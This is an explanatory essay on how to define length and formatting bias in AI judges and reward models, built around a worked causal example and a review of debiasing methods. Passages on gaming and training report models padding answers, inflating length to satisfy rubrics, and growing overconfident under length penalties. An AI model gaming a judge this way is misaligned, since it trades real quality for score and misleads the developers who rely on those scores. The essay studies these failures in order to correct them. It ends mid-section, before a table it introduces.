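# Defining bias in AI judges when length, confidence or formatting also affects quality

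## How AI judges score answers, with a worked example

An AI judge is a model that scores or ranks answers written by language models. Developers use AI judges to train new models and compare finished ones because human readers are slow and expensive. Judges tend to give higher scores to answers that are longer, sound confident or use formatting such as numbered lists. Part of this effect is justified, since a longer answer may tell the reader more and a list may be easier to follow than a paragraph. Researchers commonly describe the effect as bias, but a definition of bias has to separate the justified part from the rest. That requires distinguishing an answer's quality, which is how good it is for its purpose, from its score, which is the number or verdict the judge gives it.

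### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model takes a question and one answer and outputs a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers usually build one. They attach a small extra layer to a language model, and this layer computes a score from the model's internal state at the end of the answer. They train the model on pairs of answers to the same question, where a person has marked one answer in each pair as better.

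The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score does not change the probability. For each training pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

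This loss doesn't account for why a person chose one answer over another. If people tended to choose longer answers, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, whether people liked the extra information or only the appearance of effort. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula and adds that real preferences often violate them. One is that a single number determines what people prefer. A reader may value the extra information in a long answer but resent the time it takes to read, and a reward model has to combine both into one score.

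An LLM judge is a large language model that receives judging instructions, a question and one or two answers. It replies in text, with a score for a single answer or a verdict on which of two is better. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, that lists depth and level of detail among the factors to consider. The prompt also contains the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." No judge can follow both instructions literally, because detail takes words. Presumably the prompt's writers meant that length in itself should not affect the score, which is an implicit definition of bias.

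In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call reward models discriminative judges and LLM judges generative judges. This distinction has become less clear in practice. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report using a "Generative Reward Model" in training for tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

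### Leaderboards and training

The simplest summary of many verdicts is the win rate, the percentage of comparisons that a model wins against a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains how the AlpacaEval benchmark computes it. The tested model and the baseline answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, an LLM judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities times 100, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

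Length can change this figure considerably. The baseline at the time was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. When Dubois and colleagues prompted it to be as concise as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%. When they prompted it to give as much detail as possible, the win rate was 64.3%. They then proposed a win rate that adjusts for length. However, we can't tell from these two results alone how much of the difference is bias. The concise prompt asked for all the necessary information, so a fall to 22.9% looks excessive, but a more detailed answer may still be better for many readers.

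Leaderboards in late 2026 use more elaborate versions of the same procedure. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, describes several that the company runs itself. In its GDPval-AA test, models complete 220 professional tasks, and one of three LLM judges from different laboratories compares each pair of anonymous submissions. A Bradley–Terry calculation then finds the ratings that best fit all the verdicts, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The company's AA-Briefcase test includes separate comparisons for presentation quality, so a professional-looking document earns credit by design. For HealthBench, which consists of free-text replies to conversations, the company reports a score adjusted for length. Each choice is a decision about what should count, and the two need not conflict, since a business document and a health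 answer serve different purposes.

In training, the judge's score becomes the target. Lambert describes two ways to use a reward model. Developers can generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or they can use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge overrates length, both methods favor longer answers. Developers sometimes use the same judge for training and testing. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one LLM judge supplied the reward for training a small model and also scored the results on four benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. A judge that overrates length could then inflate both the training reward and the reported improvement, and readers could not detect this from the benchmark scores.

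### A longer answer that deserves part of its higher score

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The short answer reads: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long one makes the same three claims in about forty words, and the extra words are padding, meaning they add no information. For example, stronger muscles become "muscular fortification", and better cardiovascular health becomes "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality".

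But the long answer also names jogging and cycling, gives a figure of at least 30 minutes a day, and mentions resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol. Bharadwaj and colleagues present the pair as an example of verbosity, and their method aims to change one feature of an answer while keeping its other meaningful features the same. Here the change also added some information, and the 30-minute figure and the mention of resistance training are useful to someone planning an exercise routine.

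Suppose a judge scores the long answer two points higher. Some of that lead comes from the useful details, and some may come from the phrase "muscular fortification". We can't tell from the two points alone how much each contributed.

### Causal graphs

Several definitions of bias divide such a lead according to its causes, which they represent with causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes stand for variables, such as an answer's length or correctness. An arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly influences the second. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) points out that leaving out an arrow asserts that there is no direct effect.

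A path is a chain of arrows that links two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. If they all point forwards, the path is directed and carries influence from its first node to its last. Length might affect quality along two directed paths, one through the information the extra words carry and one through the burden they place on the reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) states that whether an influence counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the graph left out information and burden, it would have a single arrow from length to quality.

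The arrows show which variables depend on which, and structural equations specify how. In the encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame multiplied by a variable that is 1 when the meat is on the grill. Each equation runs one way, from causes on the right to an effect on the left. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) treats a predictor as another node, with arrows coming in from its inputs and none going out. A judge's score fits this pattern because it depends on the answer and does not alter it.

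The equations let us distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Observing a low flame means looking at occasions when the flame happened to be low. Setting the flame means overriding its equation, for instance by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match, while leaving every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into the flame. The usual notation for setting X to the value x is do(X = x).

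Observing a variable and setting it can give different estimates of its effect. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training program. People with more education or stronger motivation may be more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work, with or without the program. Comparing participants with non-participants therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effect of who signed up. Assigning people to the program, instead of letting them choose, removes the effect of who signed up. Comparing longer answers with shorter ones raises the same problem if the longer answers come from better writers.

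### The example and its four judges

A small model with invented numbers makes it possible to calculate what each definition of bias implies. It has the following variables:

- L is length, 0 for a short answer and 1 for a long one.
- I is information, and I = 2L.
- B is the burden on the reader, and B = L.
- K is correctness, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- U is all other merit, such as clear style. It varies at random from answer to answer, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

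Quality is then

Q = 2K + I − 0.5B + U

A correct answer is worth two points more than a wrong one. Making an answer long adds two points for the extra information and subtracts half a point for trying the reader's patience, so it raises the answer's quality by 1.5 points.

Length does not cause correctness, so the graph has no arrow from L to K. The two are still correlated because abler writers write longer answers and are also right more often, which the graph shows with arrows from ability to both length and correctness. In this example, 70% of long answers are correct, against 40% of short ones. The average quality of long answers is 2 × 0.7 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.9, and that of short answers is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The observed gap is therefore 2.1 points, but changing only the length from short to long would raise quality by 1.5. The other 0.6 arises because abler writers tend to write the long answers.

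The calculation assumes that I = 2L still holds when somebody sets the length. Wang and colleagues warn that an intervention can change equations that were supposed to stay fixed, and this could easily happen with writing. A writer with more to say will write more, but one told to fill a page may pad.

Four judges score the answers. The table gives each judge's formula and its scores for three answers whose other merit is average (U = 0). The first row shows quality for comparison.

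| | Formula | Short, correct | Long, correct | Long, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2K + I − 0.5B + U | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Judge 1 | 2K + I + 0.8L + U | 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Judge 2 | 2K + 1.5I − 0.5B + U | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Judge 3 | 2K + U | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Judge 4 | K + I − 0.5B + U | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Judge 1 gives correctness and information their proper weight, but it adds 0.8 points for length itself and deducts nothing for the burden on the reader, so it scores a long answer 1.3 points too high. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the long correct answer a 94% chance of beating the short correct one, compared with 82% based on the difference in quality.

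Judge 2 deducts the burden correctly and gives no bonus for length itself, but it counts information at one and a half times its worth, so a long answer gains an undeserved point. Unlike Judge 1's bonus, that point comes from information, which readers want.

Judge 3 counts neither information nor burden. It gives the same score to two answers that match in correctness and other merit, whatever their length, even though the long one is better by 1.5 points. A developer who tried to remove all influence of length from a judge might end up with one like this.

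Judge 4 gives everything that length brings the same weight it has in quality, but gives correctness only half its weight. This fault resembles what Zhou and colleagues call a judgment error, which is a misreading of quality caused by limited knowledge or reasoning rather than a response to irrelevant features. It still lowers the scores of long answers more, by 0.7 points on average compared with 0.4 for short ones, because long answers are more often correct.

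A single comparison doesn't reliably show which of these faults a judge has. The short correct answer is half a point better than the long wrong one, but Judges 1, 2 and 4 all rank the long wrong answer higher. Judge 4 does so without misjudging length. Judge 3 ranks the answers correctly even though it gives no credit for useful information.

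## Ways in which a feature can properly count

A feature such as length or formatting can relate to an answer's quality in three ways. It may be part of quality or contribute to it, as when a numbered list makes steps easier to follow. It may be only evidence of quality. For example, if careful writers tend to write more, a reader can treat length as a sign of care even when the extra words don't improve the answer. Or it may have no connection with quality, in which case a judge has no reason to count it.

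In the worked example, length is both a cause of quality and evidence of it. It raises quality by 1.5 points, and it predicts another 0.6 points because long answers are more often correct. Judge 1 also adds 0.8 points for length itself, which reflects no difference in quality. A definition of bias therefore has to specify how much of the judge's response to length each relation can justify, not just whether length is relevant.

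### Three hard cases

Lawyers often have good reason to prefer a long answer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects practising attorneys' verdicts on answers to 30 legal tasks. One task asks for a detailed chart of the harms a witness alleged, quoted word for word, and a short answer would probably leave some out. The rubrics that legal experts wrote for each task award points for substance, structure and style and deduct points for irrelevant material. Under such a rubric, extra length earns points only when the added text contains something the rubric rewards.

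The same feature can improve one answer and spoil another, depending on the purpose. Bullet points help a cook follow a recipe, but they make sympathy in a condolence letter read like a checklist. Similarly, in educational testing, Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) explains that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but is a proper part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) applies the point to length, noting that an argument in a five-paragraph essay needs room to develop, while readers expect an email to be concise.

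A confident wrong diagnosis shows the difference between being evidence of quality and affecting it. If doctors who sound sure are right more often than doctors who hedge, confidence is evidence that a diagnosis is correct, but it doesn't make the diagnosis correct. When the diagnosis is wrong, confidence makes the answer worse because the patient is less likely to seek a second opinion. Once a judge has determined that the diagnosis is wrong, it no longer needs confidence as evidence and should count it against the answer. Similarly, if the judge in the worked example had the correctness of each answer, the 0.6 points for length as evidence would disappear and the 1.5 points for its effect would remain.

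### Length as evidence for a judge that cannot check

Often a judge doesn't know whether an answer is correct. Economists have studied the equivalent problem in hiring, where an employer can't observe how productive an applicant will be. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) defines statistical discrimination as using observable characteristics as a proxy for unobservable ones that matter to the outcome. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, the employer instead cares about a worker's identity for its own sake (*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, 2022). Judge 1's bonus for length resembles a taste, whereas a judge that favors long answers because they are more often right is discriminating statistically.

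Edmund Phelps proposed the basic model in 1972. In the version that Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out, an employer sees a test score y, which equals the applicant's true skill q plus a random error u. The employer's best estimate of skill is

estimate = (1 − γ)α + γy, where γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

Here α is the average skill of the applicant's group and γ is the reliability of the test, which runs from 0 to 1. The estimate does not depend on the group average when the test is perfect (γ = 1), and equals the group average when the test is worthless (γ = 0). When γ is between 0 and 1, two applicants with the same test score get different estimates if their groups have different averages.

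For an AI judge, the test score corresponds to its own fallible reading of the answer, and the groups are long and short answers. If a judge in the worked example can assess information, burden and other merit but not correctness, it would estimate that correctness contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 points to a long answer and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to a short one. The difference is the 0.6 points that length is worth as evidence. If the judge can also check correctness with 80% accuracy, about 90% of the long answers that pass the check and 73% of the short ones are correct, so among these answers length is worth only 0.35 points as evidence. With 95% accuracy, the figure falls to 0.10. A judge therefore has less justification for relying on length when it can check answers more accurately.

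Aigner and Cain argue that an employer who follows Phelps's formula is not practising economic discrimination, because all workers are paid what the employer can expect them to produce and each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They add that where the group averages really differ, equal pay for equal test scores would discriminate against the more productive group. The same argument applies to the judge that can't check correctness. If half of all answers are long, 55% of answers are correct overall. A judge that didn't use length as evidence would give every answer 1.1 points for correctness, which is 0.3 too few for the average long answer and 0.3 too many for the average short one.

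This defence works only if the judge's assumptions about long and short answers are accurate. Aigner and Cain expect competition to drive out employers who persistently misjudge a group, but a reward model keeps the weight it learned to give length until someone retrains it. The defence also fails for Judge 1, which already counts correctness in full, so length gives it no further information.

Essay marking shows how hard it can be to establish the right assumptions. Fleckenstein and colleagues asked whether markers use length as an "appropriate heuristic" or show "judgment bias". They analysed professional raters' scores for 2,389 English essays by secondary school students in Germany and Switzerland. Measures of the students' English proficiency and background accounted for 38% of the variation in scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. The increase might indicate bias, but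 longer essays may also have contained better arguments, which the proficiency measures would not capture.

In Fleckenstein and colleagues' second study, 84 trainee teachers marked essays chosen so that length was unrelated to the professional score. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70. Either the trainees undervalued length or the professionals overvalued it, in which case a long essay with a professional score of 3 was worse than a short essay with the same score. The researchers trust the professionals more because of their training, but the scores alone fit both explanations.

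### What the good short answer loses

An estimate can be right on average for a group and still be wrong for most of its members. The table shows this for the judge that can't check correctness, using answers of otherwise average merit.

| Answer | Share of answers of that length | Quality | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Short, wrong | 60% | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
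| Long, correct | 70% | 3.5 | 2.9 | −0.6 |
| Long, wrong | 30% | 1.5 | 2.9 | +1.4 |

The errors average zero at each length, as the argument from economics requires, but a correct short answer loses 1.2 points, twice as much as a correct long one. The same pattern appears in Aigner and Cain's model of wages. A worker of skill q receives on average (1 − γ)α + γq, so at every skill level, members of the group with the lower average skill earn less on average than equally skilled members of the other group. Aigner and Cain accept that some unequal treatment of individuals is inevitable when information is imperfect, and distinguish this from discrimination against a group. They also concede that paying people their expected productivity is not necessarily good social policy.

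The person who asked the question has an interest in getting the better answer, though the answer itself has no claim to fair treatment. In the table, the judge prefers the long wrong answer to the short correct one, although the short one is half a point better. Ignoring length as evidence would remove the unequal penalty, since correct answers of either length would then lose 0.9 points. The loss of accuracy is modest here, with the judge's mean squared error rising from 0.90 to 0.99. A developer might reasonably accept that loss to protect good short answers, or work on a better check instead.

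### When writers aim at the judge

Workers in Phelps's model can't change their group, but a writer can easily make an answer longer. *Strategic Classification* (2015) uses the word "gaming" for behavior that is within the rules but gives someone an unintended advantage. It connects gaming with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming from improvement by whether true quality improves. In their example, a software company favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The policy encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers merely happen to contribute more, applicants can raise their chances by contributing without gaining skill. In both cases, contributions predict skill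 before anyone responds to the policy.

Padding in the worked example is gaming in this sense. If a writer makes a short answer of average merit longer without adding information, its expected quality falls from 0.8 to 0.3 because the extra words burden the reader. The judge that can't check correctness accounts for the burden and the lack of new information, but it also treats length as evidence that the answer is correct, so it raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9. As more writers pad, the share of long answers that are correct falls below 70%, and a judge that still assumes 70% overrates them.

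Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a mere sign of quality can encourage improvement rather than gaming if people find it easier to change the sign together with its cause than to change the sign alone. For example, a judge that rewards length might prompt a human expert to do more research if filling pages without it were harder. A language model can produce padding with almost no extra effort, so this is less likely to happen in training.

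Several training results fit that concern. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning doubled the average length of a model's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments). A method that rescaled the reward to discourage needless length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while adding only seven tokens to the average answer, so the improvement evidently did not require the extra length.

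Checklists don't remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as the model satisfied more rubric items that checked whether something was present. Some of that growth may have been useful content, but longer answers also contain more claims, any of which may be wrong. The paper reports these as correlations and does not establish that the rubrics caused the growth.

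A judge's assumption can also come true because the judge acts on it. Kenneth Arrow's 1973 theory, which Fang and Moro contrast with Phelps's, assumes groups of equal ability. If employers expect less of one group, its members gain less from acquiring skills, so fewer do, and the expectation becomes accurate. Something similar could happen in training. If a judge gives short answers low scores whatever their content, training does little to improve the model's short answers, and length continues to predict quality. The assumption's accuracy alone would then be a weak defence, because the judge would be partly responsible for it.

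### Messick's two faults of a test

Messick describes two ways a test can fail to measure its construct, the quality it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance arises when something outside the construct affects the scores. For instance, difficult reading passages in a test of subject knowledge lower the scores of people who know the subject but read poorly, and clues in the format can let others answer correctly without knowing the subject. Construct under-representation arises when a test leaves out part of the construct.

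Judge 1's bias toward length corresponds to irrelevant variance, because length itself is not part of quality. Judge 3's overcorrection corresponds to under-representation, because it leaves out information and burden, which are part of quality. Messick holds that both threats are present in every assessment, and one can make the other harder to detect. For example, a judge that gave a bonus of 0.8 for length but ignored information and burden would score long answers 0.8 points higher than otherwise equal short ones, although they deserve a lead of 1.5 points. It would appear to undervalue length while still rewarding padding.

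The correspondence is not exact. Judge 4 gives correctness too little weight, a kind of under-representation unrelated to correcting for length. Judge 2 responds only to aspects of quality but gives information one and a half times its proper weight. Messick's distinction between relevant and irrelevant influences doesn't readily capture this fault, because the influence is relevant but has too much weight.

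Correcting one irrelevant influence can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. They call this bias substitution. They use "overcorrection" only for a correction that makes the trained model's answers worse without shifting its behavior toward another irrelevant feature.

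### Necessary, sufficient and informative features

Researchers who study text classifiers often call a feature spurious if a classifier should not rely on it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that the term covers two cases. One is an irrelevant feature, such as a film director's name in a review, because replacing the name doesn't change whether the review is favorable. The other is a feature that matters but isn't enough on its own, such as the word "not" when judging whether one sentence contradicts another. Deleting "not" can change the right answer, so even a perfect reader must take account of it.

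They express the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, in examples that have both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither. A feature's spuriousness is 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. The director's name scores low on both, while "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency.

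Joshi and colleagues mention text length as a feature to which the analysis could apply. In the worked example, the result depends on the threshold for a good answer. If a good answer needs a quality of at least 2.5, then among answers of average other merit, only long correct ones pass. Each would fail if it were short, so length has a necessity of 1. All short answers fail, but the 40% that are correct would pass if they were long, so length has a sufficiency of 0.4. If the threshold is 1.75 instead, correct answers pass and wrong ones fail at either length, so both probabilities are 0 and length looks as irrelevant as the director's name. Yet its effect on quality is 1.5 points in both cases. Necessity and sufficiency suit yes-or-no labels better than the graded scores that most judges give.

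The distinction matters when deciding which features to remove from a model. Joshi and colleagues removed information about particular features from a classifier's internal representation of its input. Removing a planted "!!", which was irrelevant, made little difference to accuracy, but removing the overlap in wording between two sentences, which often matters to whether one follows from the other, lowered accuracy sharply. Removing information about length from a judge might similarly lower its accuracy on tasks where a good answer needs to be long.

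*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two properties that the word "spurious" tends to merge. A feature is informative if knowing it helps to predict the label. A label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature would not change the label. Eisenstein imagines reviewers who mostly like pizza and dislike sushi. If 80% of pizza reviews are favorable, the word "pizza" is informative, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review favorable. If "is" and "isn't" each appear equally often in favorable and unfavorable reviews, neither word is informative alone, but swapping them can reverse a review's meaning.

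If abler writers wrote longer answers but length had no effect on quality, length would be informative even though quality was invariant to it. Length could also affect quality without being informative. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 quality points, a long answer earns 1.5, and 95% of short answers but only 20% of long ones are correct. Average quality would then be 1.9 at both lengths, so a judge couldn't predict quality from length alone, yet making any particular answer long would still raise its quality by 1.5 points. A correlation between length and quality, or the lack of one, therefore can't establish whether a judge should respond to length. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. For length, that means knowing what the extra words do for the reader.

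## Requiring scores that ignore the feature

The strictest definition counts any influence of length on the score as bias, so an unbiased judge's scores must not depend on length. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing what the extra words do for the reader. The requirement has a statistical version and a causal version, and a judge can meet one while failing the other.

### Parity and counterfactual invariance

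The statistical version is parity, which requires scores to have the same distribution at every length across the answers a judge sees. Fairness researchers call it demographic parity when the feature is membership of a social group. A bank would meet it by approving the same share of loan applications from every group. Researchers often check a weaker condition, zero correlation between length and score. If there are only two lengths, this means long and short answers have the same average score.

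The causal version compares an answer with other versions of itself. Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study "stress tests", in which researchers change a part of a text that shouldn't matter, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and see whether a model's prediction changes. They call a model counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the prediction. For a judge f, invariance to length means that

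f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all lengths z and z′

where X(z) is the answer as it would have been at length z.

The table applies both versions to the worked example. The first column gives the average score of long answers minus that of short ones. The second gives the change in score when someone makes a short answer long, which adds both information and burden. The third gives the change when someone pads the answer, which adds burden but no information.

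| | Long minus short, on average | Same answer made long | Same answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Judge 1 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Judge 2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Judge 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

No judge achieves parity. Judge 3 ignores length, so it is counterfactually invariant, but it still scores long answers 0.6 points higher on average because it rewards correctness and long answers are more often correct. A perfect judge, whose scores equalled quality, would fail both versions, and by a wider margin than Judge 3.

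The two versions also conflict. Suppose a judge gives a points for correctness and b points for everything length brings. Invariance requires b = 0. Since 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct, equal averages require 0.3a + b = 0. Both conditions hold only if a = 0, so the judge would give no credit for correctness. A judge that gives correctness its proper two points can achieve equal averages only by deducting 0.6 points from every long answer.

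### Edits that leave the meaning alone

Most research on LLM judges assumes the causal version but applies it only to edits that supposedly don't affect meaning. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call a judge biased when inputs that "differ only in semantics-irrelevant surface attributes receive systematically different scores". They describe this as the field's standard convention. Formally, an unbiased judge gives an answer the same expected score before and after any edit that preserves its facts and logic.

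To test for length bias, Xu and colleagues had a language model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to each answer. They asked people to rate the rewritten answers and found that the rewriting preserved quality. The definition depends on this check, because an explanatory phrase could help some readers and annoy others.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in CALM, a set of automated tests for 12 suspected biases. The length test uses 500 questions in mathematics and science, each with a fairly good answer and a weaker one. A language model lengthens one answer, under instructions to stay within the scope of the original. The judge compares the pair before and after the lengthening, and CALM treats any change in the verdict as a sign of bias.

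The six judges kept their verdicts in 88% to 98% of these comparisons, and in at least 97% when they repeated a comparison unchanged. The lengthening therefore had a real but modest effect. The figures don't show its direction, and Ye and colleagues found that some judges disliked very wordy answers while others preferred them. The figures also depend on how far apart the two answers were before the lengthening. Judge 1's 0.8-point reward for padding can't reverse a verdict between answers it scores two points apart. Ye and colleagues suggest a similar reason why biases appeared weaker on factual questions than on their other material.

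CALM's written description of the bias is narrower than its test. The description covers favoring longer responses even when they are less clear, less accurate or worse than shorter ones, but the test checks only whether the verdict stayed the same, regardless of quality. In the worked example, padding lowers quality by half a point. Judges 2 and 4 lower their scores by exactly that amount, and if this changed a verdict, CALM would count the change as bias. Judge 3 would always pass because its score doesn't account for the burden on the reader.

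*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) ties the permitted edits to the judge's rubric. An edit, such as reformatting, may change anything except content that bears on the rubric's criteria. Whether a score change caused by formatting counts as bias therefore depends on the rubric. If the rubric rewards readability, turning a paragraph into a list can affect something the judge is supposed to score.

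Feuer and colleagues measure how far a judge's scores move under such edits, then pull the scores toward a central value and add random noise, so that an edit will rarely move the reported scores by more than a chosen limit. The judge itself remains as sensitive as before. With four LLM judges, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the originals. The method limits the effect of every measured sensitivity, including any that was justified.

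Edits that preserve meaning also can't show whether a judge gives information the right weight. Judge 2 gives information 50% too much weight, yet padding changes its scores exactly as it changes quality. The error appears only when a longer answer contains more information, and these tests exclude that case.

### Making reward models independent of length

A developer who wants a reward model to be invariant to length rarely has two versions of an answer that differ only in length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into the response that would have existed if its length had been 50. They therefore aim for statistical independence between score and length, the full form of parity. Some later methods do attempt to rewrite responses to a different length.

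They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (sum of discrepancies between pairs of bins)

The discrepancy between two bins is zero when their scores have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move apart. It can detect differences in spread, which a correlation could miss, as well as differences in average. The constant λ sets how much accuracy in predicting people's choices the developer will give up to make the bins' scores more alike.

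Wang, Zhao and colleagues call independence "merely a necessary condition" for invariance. An invariant reward can depend only on the parts of an answer that length does not influence. In their causal graph, these parts are independent of length, so any reward based only on them is too. This result depends on the graph, and Veitch and colleagues show that different causal structures imply different independence conditions. In the worked example, correctness correlates with length even though length does not influence it, so Judge 3 is invariant but its scores still depend statistically on length. Penalizing that dependence would push the judge to give less credit for correctness.

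Independence doesn't guarantee invariance either. A judge could give short history answers −0.5 and long ones +0.5, and do the reverse for mathematics. If half the answers at each length concern history and half concern mathematics, then half the scores at each length are −0.5 and half are +0.5. The scores are therefore independent of length, yet making a short answer long changes its score by a full point.

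The penalty reduced the preference for length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each prompt and ranked them with several reward models. Models trained with a larger λ ranked shorter responses higher. Language models trained with the penalized rewards also did better against a common baseline than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to find a feature that is clearly irrelevant. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. In the prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is true and may be a good reply. A model trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 93% of test prompts. The independence penalty reduced this to 63%, and a version that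 treated preferred and rejected answers separately reduced it to 20%.

Other methods aim only for zero correlation. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs and trains their sum to predict people's choices. Training also pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to. The developer then discards the first and uses the second to train a language model. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. It also produced language models that scored higher than others whose responses had the same average length, although a comparison at equal length can't show whether that length suited the question.

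Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead correct the scores of a reward model that is already trained. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They assume that the expected difference in true reward between two answers is zero, whatever their lengths. On that assumption, any trend in scores with length is bias, so they estimate the trend with a smooth curve and subtract it from the scores.

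The assumption fails in the worked example, where long answers are better by 2.1 points on average. Subtracting each judge's own trend takes 3.4 points from Judge 1's scores for long answers, 3.1 from Judge 2's and 0.6 from Judge 3's. All three judges then have the same formula:

corrected score = 2K + U − 0.6L

Subtracting 2.1 points from a perfect judge's score for each long answer would also produce this formula. The correction removes Judge 1's unjustified bonus, but also the credit for useful information. The corrected judges give a short correct answer 2 points and a long correct one 1.4, although the long one is better by 1.5.

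Even so, the correction improved most of the reward models that Huang and colleagues tested. Their best version, which also subtracted a fixed penalty per character, raised the scores of 33 models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The average size of the correlation with length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A similar correction for the number of lists in an answer gained 1.86 points. On this benchmark, then, the models' preference for length probably did more harm than the correction.

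### The cost in accuracy

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found a case where removing the correlation with length made reward models less accurate. They argue that people want different lengths for different questions. A request to "Explain to me like I'm five" invites detail, while a question about what makes garlic spicy can have a short answer.

Bu and colleagues trained reward models from Vicuna-7B, a small language model, using WebGPT, a collection of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-domain questions. They compared their own adaptive method with an ordinary reward model and two baselines. The baselines were ODIN and a model trained on data balanced so that the longer answer was preferred no more often than the shorter one.

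The adaptive method has separate outputs for quality and length, as ODIN does, but it keeps the length output. A third component reads only the question and decides how much weight length should have:

reward = quality output + (weight for this question) × (length output)

Bu and colleagues also labelled each comparison "length-neutral" if people had chosen the shorter answer and "length-sensitive" otherwise. The table gives the share of human choices that each model predicted correctly, the correlation of its scores with length, and its failure rate in each group.

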